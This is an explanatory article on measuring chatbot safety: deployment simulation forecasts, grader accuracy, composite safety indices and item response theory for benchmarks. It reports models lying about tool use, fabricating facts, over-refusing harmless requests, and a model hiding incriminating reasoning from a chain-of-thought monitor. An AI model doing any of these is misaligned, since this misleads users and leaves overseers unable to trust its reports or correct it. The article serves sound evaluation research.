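The classifier's mistakes matter much less here than in the correction formula, because people decide what counts as a violation. A poor classifier makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. YouTube also revises the sample sizes every day, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests comparing shorter periods as well, since a 90-day average could be slow to reflect a sudden change.

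Oversampling doesn't remove the need to sample the low-risk group. Each violation found there represents so many unsampled views that it adds 0.04 percentage points to the day's estimate, a fifth of the total. If a chatbot's harmful replies were a hundred times rarer, most daily samples from its low-risk group would contain none.

AI companies also target their sampling. LASER, a tool announced on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Targeting helps find failures, but the share of failures among the selected conversations is not the harm rate across all traffic. Estimating that rate requires reweighting the results to account for how the conversations were selected.

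### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Sampling live traffic reveals a problem only after users have encountered it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses to estimate the rates before release. Deployment Simulation has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
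2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Label the replies with a fixed grader for each known kind. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 to look something up, GPT-5.4 gets the same request. The grader, another language model with written instructions, checks whether GPT-5.4 invents a search result.

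The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The researchers removed identifying details and included only users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers' software and conversations with attached files. People who want to misuse a chatbot may well prefer some of those channels, so the rates in the sample could differ from those in the whole service.

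Of the 20 tracked categories, 11 covered disallowed content, such as hate and unsafe replies about self-harm. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty and similar misconduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to work in the background.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real traffic from the second and third weeks after release. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

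| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

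The forecast that lying about tools would triple was very accurate, and no one could have made it from GPT-5.2's rate alone. The forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half was worse than having no forecast, because the rate rose.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would be a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5 across the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4.

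The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across three releases, is similarly unimpressive. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets this broad order right will correlate well with the actual rates. For comparison, GPT-5.2's actual rates correlate with GPT-5.4's at about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered a test of whether the simulation beats the assumption of no change. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not overall (p = 0.66). The registered score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's large gain in accuracy on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

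The simulation did better when rates had changed substantially. For 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be, so a developer who sees a forecast of a large rise still has to decide whether to believe it.

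The other comparison was with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, which covers nine of the categories. Across three releases, these categories had 13 large changes. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly, and the hard prompts predicted 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Without those three changes, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the hard prompts on 7. The simulation still has the advantage of working in categories where the models pass every hard prompt, but 13 changes are too few to tell how much more accurate it is.

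The researchers converted hard-prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. With only three points, each line is uncertain. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation's predictions were closer to the actual rates than the lines' predictions in six of nine categories (p = 0.047).

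That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and those forecasts did not significantly beat either the hard prompts (p = 0.13) or the previous rates (p = 0.64). After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the comparison methods. The corrections made their own method look worse, but they also mean that the final analysis was not fixed in advance. The researchers say the result should not count as confirmatory.

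### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

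This is encouraging, because a company can fix its simulator more easily than it can predict what users will ask. When testing coding agents, OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools so that the new model cannot damage live systems. When the imitating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and read-only network services, an AI judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones much better than chance.

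According to OpenAI, replay can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service with 100 million messages a day would have 500 failures daily. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average. By the 3/n rule, a sample of that size with no failures rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000.

Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet must be more common than known kinds to be detected. The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind, and Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is a single retrospective test, in which a search of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

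Companies may be able to estimate how often rarer failures occur without replaying billions of messages. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, start with a version of the model that has had less safety training and fails often. They blend it with the safer model in different proportions, measure how the failure rate falls as the safer model's share increases, and extend the trend to the safer model itself. The estimate is reliable only if the trend continues smoothly into the range where nobody has observed a failure.

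### When the grader is wrong both times

A successful forecast shows that the grader flagged about as many replies after release as before. If the grader misses half of all harmful replies both times, the forecast still looks accurate, but the true rate is twice the measured rate. False alarms can go unnoticed in the same way. Several of the categories have rates below 10 in 100,000, so a grader that wrongly flagged 5 in every 100,000 replies could produce at least half of the flagged cases.

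Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI validated a similar monitor for coding agents. People labelled 21 real transcripts as serious misbehaviour, and the monitor caught them 97.6% of the time. With so few transcripts, the true sensitivity could easily be ten points lower. To test whether the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also removed each known kind from its instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, though it still gave 95% of them at least the next level down.

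OpenAI used replay to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would be flagged for harassment before other safeguards took effect. In the same system card, OpenAI warns that some estimates have significant biases. For example, it reports a rise in fabricated facts but suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms in that category.

A grader whose accuracy changes from one model to the next is a more difficult case. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. A 95% interval for the fall runs from about 30% to about 70%, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

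False alarms would not explain the fall either. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05% of tasks for both models, about 27 flags in each total would be false, and real cases would have fallen by a larger proportion, from 46 to 7. But the monitor works by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitors, so a drop in detection that large is not the most likely explanation. To rule it out, people would need to examine a sample of unflagged sessions from both models, looking at what the agents did as well as what they wrote. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays,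 compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects more broadly that flag counts from everyday tasks can't support a general claim that a model is better aligned. That is right about the flag counts, which are evidence about coding work inside OpenAI. OpenAI warns against reading them as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

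### Users who change their behaviour

Replay keeps the user's side of the conversation fixed, but real users adapt. If a new model is better at long tasks, people will give it longer tasks and respond to its answers in ways that the old conversations do not contain. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That is reassuring for ordinary chat with models as similar as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but much less so for a model that people use in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured.

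Usage also shifts when the model stays the same. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which seems sensible, though an unusual week would skew the results more over a shorter period.

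### What outsiders can do without the data

Independent researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations with its users. Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by people in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each.

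Estimates based on WildChat for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check a company's claim that it has cut a failure rate by a third.

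The public data are much weaker for agents. In six categories connected with tool use and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and in 3% of the sampled conversations the user sends only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of deception harder to spot.

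Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. They acknowledge that this judge might favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used a second judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model, so the check does little to rule out such a bias. A judge from another company would be a better test, and any outside researcher could run it on the same conversations.

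## How composite safety scores are built

OpenAI's replays produced 20 misbehaviour rates for a single model, some rising and others falling. People choosing a chatbot, or ranking the companies that make them, usually want one number, which a composite score provides. Its builders choose indicators, put them on one scale, weight them, combine them and often convert the result into grades. Every step involves a judgement that can change the ranking.

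The standard guide to building composite scores is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is about ranking countries, but the same arithmetic applies to scoring chatbots and companies. Its running example is the Technology Achievement Index, a UN score that combines eight indicators, such as patents, internet access and years of schooling.

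### Indicators and scales

A composite score gives zero weight to anything its builders leave out, however much it matters, and double weight to anything they include twice. Double counting is harder to notice. The handbook's example is a score for online business that includes both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which have a correlation of 0.88. These may measure the same thing or two different stages of going online, and it's impossible to tell which from the correlation alone.

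Indicators also come in different units. A common way to put them on one scale is min-max scaling:

scaled score = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

Suppose chatbot A gives bad dosage advice in 1% of conversations and chatbot B in 2%. If the best product scores 1 and the worst scores 0, A gets 1 and B gets 0. Adding a third chatbot with an error rate of 11% raises B's score to 0.9, although B hasn't changed. Ranking the products avoids the influence of extreme values but treats small and large gaps the same. A builder can instead measure every product against a fixed reference, so that new products don't affect existing scores, but the scores then depend on the reference chosen.

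### Weights and averages

Most composites use a weighted arithmetic mean. The main alternative is a weighted geometric mean. For scaled scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the formulas are:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With three equally weighted scores, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product. Here are three invented chatbots, scored from 0 to 100:

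| | Dosage questions | Refusing weapons help | Suicidal users | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 | 56.5 |
| System B | 80 | 80 | 41 | 67 | 64.0 |
| System C | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65.0 |

The arithmetic mean ranks A first and C last, while the geometric mean ranks C first and A last. System A responds terribly to suicidal users, but its two 95s offset this in the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores. In the handbook's more extreme example, scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 6, the same as four sixes, but a geometric mean of only 2.14.

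The weights in an arithmetic mean determine how much a gain in one area offsets a loss in another. If weapons refusals count for half of the total and the other two areas for a quarter each, one extra point on weapons offsets a loss of two points on suicidal users. The OECD handbook therefore warns against reading such weights as measures of importance. It also notes that equal weighting is still a choice, and that it can hide the lack of any good basis for choosing other weights.

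Even when benchmarks are weighted equally, those with more widely spread scores can have more influence on the ranking. If every chatbot scores between 97 and 99 on four benchmarks and between 60 and 95 on a fifth, the fifth largely decides the order.

If a strength in one area shouldn't make up for a weakness in another, it may be better not to average the scores at all. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication, and proposes "yellow lines" and "red lines" as early warnings. A good result on persuasion can't make up for crossing a line on biology. The drawback is that readers get several results instead of one, and some are vague. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

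### Testing a ranking

Since builders can defend several sets of choices, the handbook recommends calculating the score under many of them. For the technology index, it varies six things:

- how to fill in missing data;
- how to scale the indicators;
- which indicator to leave out, if any;
- how to combine them;
- which weighting method to use;
- which of 20 experts supplies the weights.

A computer picks an option at random for each choice in the scoring method, calculates the ranking, and repeats this many times. Each country gets a range of ranks instead of a single one.

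The next step is to find out which choice matters most. The handbook uses this measure:

Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

Y is a country's rank, Xᵢ is one of the choices, E is the average and V is the variance. Suppose a country ranks 5th on average with an arithmetic mean and 15th with a geometric mean, and each mean is used in half of the runs. The variance of those two averages is 25. If the variance of the country's rank over all runs is 50, S is 25/50 = 0.5, so the choice of mean accounts for half of the variance in its rank.

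South Korea's rank depends heavily on the method. With equal weights, it ranks 5th of 23 countries under an arithmetic mean and 16th under a geometric mean, apparently because its values for royalties and internet access are very low. It ranks 2nd under an arithmetic mean with weights that experts derived by comparing indicators in pairs, because those weights favour technology exports and science students. Finland is in the top three under all of these methods. Based on the handbook's published rankings, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean moves a country three places on average.

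A ranking can pass every such robustness test and still be useless if the indicators are wrong. The handbook states explicitly that robustness does not make up for a weak idea of what the score should measure.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The best-known composite for AI companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The number of indicators is in brackets:

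| Company | Score | Grade | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
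| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents and press reports. They also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter for each domain they were assigned. The letters stand for numbers on the scale that US universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ through 4.0, 3.7 and 3.3 down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains:

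company score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6

The domains have equal weights, but the indicators within each domain have no set weights, so each reviewer decides which matter most. In the governance domain, one reviewer might care mainly about a company's legal structure and another about how it has treated whistleblowers, so they can give different grades even if they agree on every fact. If a reviewer weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four on existential safety would make up 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing 1.7%. That difference seems sensible, since the information-sharing indicators include whether a company signed particular pledges.

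Fixed weights make a score easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's scoring sheet *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives equal weight to how well a company covers known risks and how well it justifies leaving any out. Anthropic got 50% and 10%, so its score for that part is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to the safety frameworks of twelve companies. It reports that a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Nobody can calculate a figure like this for the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers don't write down their weights.

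Letting experts use discretion has some value because they can disregard a document that changes nothing, which would still earn credit under a fixed checklist. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this discretion makes scoring somewhat less consistent.

Missing evidence is a harder problem. The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it can't verify what companies report. It doesn't assess how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing information. When judging governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at those companies. Following the handbook would mean treating this as a choice about missing data and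 calculating the ranking both ways.

### What the letters hide

The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. A B− is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+ and OpenAI's 2.28 becomes a C. Rounding to the closest grade instead would give them a B− and a C+. However, the report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its scorecard but as a C+ in the text of its results section.

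This rule explains why Z.ai ranks just above Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba's letter grades are equal or better in every domain. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, so two companies with an F can have very different scores. For example, Z.ai might have averaged 0.6 on risk assessment and Alibaba 0.1. The scorecard gives only letters for the domains, so readers can't see where Z.ai made up the difference. Averaging the values of the letters instead would give Alibaba 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57, reversing their order.

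The real gap of 0.01 is too small to mean anything. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises the lower-scoring company from a D to a D+. That company's domain average rises by 0.075 and its overall score by 0.0125, which is enough to reverse the two companies' ranking.

### From one edition to the next

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. Its score fell by 0.03 points, from 2.31 in the earlier edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 points, but its grade stayed at C.

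An overall score can also stay almost the same while the domain grades change substantially. Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66, but all six of its domain grades differ from those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Risk assessment fell from B to C+ and information sharing from A− to B+, while the other four rose. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment also fell from B to C+, yet the institute reports that OpenAI now leads that domain.

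Some of these changes may come from turnover among the reviewers. Two of the eight left and one joined. Suppose the six who stayed gave a company an average of 2.25 in both editions, and the two who left had given it 2.50. The old average would be 2.31. If the new reviewer also gave it 2.25, the new average would be 2.25, a fall twice as large as OpenAI's with no change at the company. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of how much the reviewers disagreed. It could publish the average of the six who graded both editions without revealing individual grades.

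The current-harms domain also gained two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use. Meta fell from D+ to D− in that domain. Reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, which would belong under the new incident indicator. The lower grade may therefore partly reflect the added indicator rather than worse conduct.

Answering the survey can also raise a company's score, because participation is one of the 37 indicators and the answers add evidence. xAI answered in Winter 2025 but not in Summer 2026, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Meta did the reverse, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. But DeepSeek answered neither time and its score fell slightly more than xAI's, so survey participation explains at most part of these changes.

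### How stable the ranking is

The index comes without a published sensitivity test, but the letters allow a rough one. Anthropic's letter is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. No choice of domain weights can reverse the order of these four on letters alone. (On the unrounded scores, OpenAI would come first if risk assessment counted for nearly everything.)

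The lower half of the ranking is less stable. Without the current-harms domain, the average letter value would be 0.54 for xAI, 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai, which would probably lift xAI from seventh place to fifth. A geometric mean doesn't work on these letter grades, because six companies have an F for existential safety, which is worth 0, so all six would tie at 0.

The index is therefore good evidence that the panel rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well above the rest, with Meta in between. There is hardly any evidence in it to support the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, or the removal of the plus sign from OpenAI's grade.

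### Scores for models

Composite scores for models usually combine test results rather than expert grades, but their builders face the same choices. Three of these scores use quite different rules.

HELM Safety, Stanford University's average of five benchmarks, scores a model between 0 and 1 on each:

HELM Safety score = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅) / 5

Three of HELM Safety's five benchmarks consist mainly of harmful requests or attempts to provoke harmful replies. One tests for social bias, and one mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Refusal therefore counts for a large share of the total score. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.9 on each of the first three benchmarks gains 0.06 overall, as much as one that improves from 0.7 to 1 on bias. The AI Safety Index, which is also an average, includes HELM Safety as one of its 37 indicators.

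AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a system by comparing it with a reference made from small open models. Its first full version uses five grades:

| Grade | Share of replies that break the benchmark's rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half of the reference's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
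| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

If the reference breaks the rules in 4% of replies, a system at 1.9% is "very good" and one at 2.1% is only "good". A system at 5.9% is also "good", though it gives nearly three times as many bad replies as the one at 2.1%. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference at 2%, the system at 1.9% would drop to "good" and the one at 5.9% to "fair". Every grade except the top one depends on the reference in this way. The grades are useful for comparing systems tested against the same reference, but a chart of grades over several years could show a decline even if every system stayed the same.

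Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, takes account of what a model is capable of. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduces its monitoring platform, which covers models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model has a capability score, a safety score and a risk index that combines the two. The announcement doesn't give the formula, but a simple invented one shows the idea:

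risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

A weak model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 50 would have a risk of 20. A strong model with a capability of 90 and a safety score of 75 would have a risk of 22.5. The strong model has the better safety score, but it could do more damage when its safeguards fail. Including capability seems right for judging the potential for catastrophe, but it would mislead a parent choosing a chatbot, because greater competence would raise a model's risk score.

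Concordia reports that in the year to late 2025 the index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These are increases in the highest value that any model has reached so far, so they are evidence about the riskiest models rather than typical ones. That maximum can never fall, even if most new models are safer than the old ones. Concordia also reports that the index for the GPT and Claude families stayed low and stable throughout.

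Concordia also publishes a "risk Pareto frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Both of the invented models above would be on it. Finding the frontier doesn't require deciding how much to weight capability relative to safety, but it doesn't show which model on the frontier is the most dangerous.

### The case for composites

The main argument for a single score is that it gets attention. Few people will read the evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, but a C+ for the best of them makes a headline. The two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says the aim is to make safety practices "visible and comparable" and to put companies under reputational pressure. The OECD handbook says composites attract public interest and make comparison easier, but presents them as a way to start a discussion. It also describes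 "non-aggregators", who would publish only the separate indicators because they consider any set of weights arbitrary.

It is not clear how much pressure the AI Safety Index exerts. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says the survey is already affecting discussions inside companies and points out that more than half of them now answer it. Participation has grown since the early days, but not lately. Five of eight companies answered in Winter 2025, and five of nine in Summer 2026. The latest edition finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. They might have retreated further without the index, but these facts are weak evidence that it works.

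Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A shared outlook probably affects the companies' grades more than their ranking. If every reviewer marked every company half a grade too low, the ranking would hardly change. The shared outlook matters more for the choice of domains, which a panel of privacy lawyers would presumably have made differently. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the score, although the institute says that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address companies' strategies for it.

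Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator assesses whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, and this is very hard to prevent once the weights are public. But this can't explain most of Mistral's result, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish weights and both scored more than twice as high.

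A score also goes out of date between editions. The Summer 2026 index lists the lack of a published safety framework among Z.ai's main failings. In November, Z.ai staff and Concordia AI published a framework for models with public weights, described in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It is uncertain whether the reviewers would accept it as the company's own, but anyone who looks up Z.ai's grade in December 2026 will see one based on evidence from early June.

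## What safety scores measure

To find out whether a safety score measures its construct, researchers use checks that psychologists developed for exams and personality tests. Here they are for a benchmark that is meant to measure whether chatbots give safe advice about medicine doses:

- **Do the items hang together?** A chatbot that handles one dosage question safely should be more likely to handle the others safely.
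- **Does the score agree with related measures?** If pharmacists rate the same chatbots, their ratings should produce a similar order.
- **Does it differ from measures of other things?** If the score simply follows general knowledge, an ordinary exam would do as well.
- **Does it predict outside outcomes?** Chatbots with better scores should go on to cause fewer poisonings per conversation.

All of these checks assume somebody can tell a safe reply from an unsafe one. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm. His team needed training sessions and several rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement. Another thought a benchmark should record such disagreement, because people in different parts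 of the world have different stereotypes in mind. If she is right, giving each reply a single pass-or-fail mark discards part of what the benchmark should measure.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. They analysed them with item response theory, a statistical method from exam research. It treats each model as a candidate, each prompt as an exam question and the reply that the benchmark rewards as the correct answer. The two-parameter version is:

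P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. On a refusal benchmark, "ability" just means a tendency to refuse. Difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of giving the rewarded reply. Discrimination is how sharply that chance changes around that point. For two prompts with a difficulty of 0, the chances are:

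| Model's ability | Low discrimination (a = 0.5) | High discrimination (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 95% |

A single answer to the second prompt is almost enough to determine which side of the threshold a model is on, whereas judging from a single answer to the first is little better than guessing.

A prompt's usefulness also depends on the models being tested. The information it provides is a² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when a model's chance of passing (P) is 50%. With a discrimination (a) of 3, a model two points above the prompt's difficulty passes 99.8% of the time, and the prompt then provides about a hundredth of its maximum information. A benchmark that nearly every model passes, called a saturated benchmark, therefore can't separate good models from better ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 AI benchmarks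 that found high or very high saturation in 29.

### Two or three properties instead of one

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a few underlying properties, or factors, that could explain why the abilities correlate. They had complete enough data for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm:

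| Benchmark | What it rewards | How it marks replies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in altered writing styles | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | AI judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
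| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Avoiding contextual harm in health | Text matching | Contextual harm |

Model abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a composite score that includes both counts nearly the same thing twice. AHB and TruthfulQA, both intended as safety benchmarks, correlate at −0.56, so models that score high on one tend to score low on the other.

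There is strong evidence that one number can't summarise all eight benchmarks. A separate analysis of the individual answers also rejected a single factor. The third factor is less certain because some statistical criteria favour two factors. The researchers regard only "at least two" as a robust conclusion.

I would be more cautious still about the names.

Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it falls under the same factor as a test of truthful answers. The contextual-harm factor consists of the only two benchmarks that score replies by matching text, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. A model that refuses in unusual words could score worse on both. Researchers could check this by having HarmBench's judge rescore the AdvBench replies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries, not necessarily validated constructs.

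### Averaging refusal with over-refusal

OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Strict models do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which has correlations of −0.77 and −0.67 with the other two. The mean correlation among the three is therefore:

(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) / 3 = −0.18

In a plain average of the three scores, a strict model loses on OR-Bench-Hard much of what it gains on the other two benchmarks, so the signal partly cancels. If the analyst reverses OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score means more refusals, both negative correlations become positive and the mean correlation rises to +0.78. The reversed composite is also easier to estimate. With 25 well-chosen prompts, its estimate has a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, compared with 0.79 for the plain average.

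Reversing the scale solves the statistical problem, but the result measures how much a model refuses, not how safe it is. These three invented models show the difference, with one refusal test and one over-refusal test:

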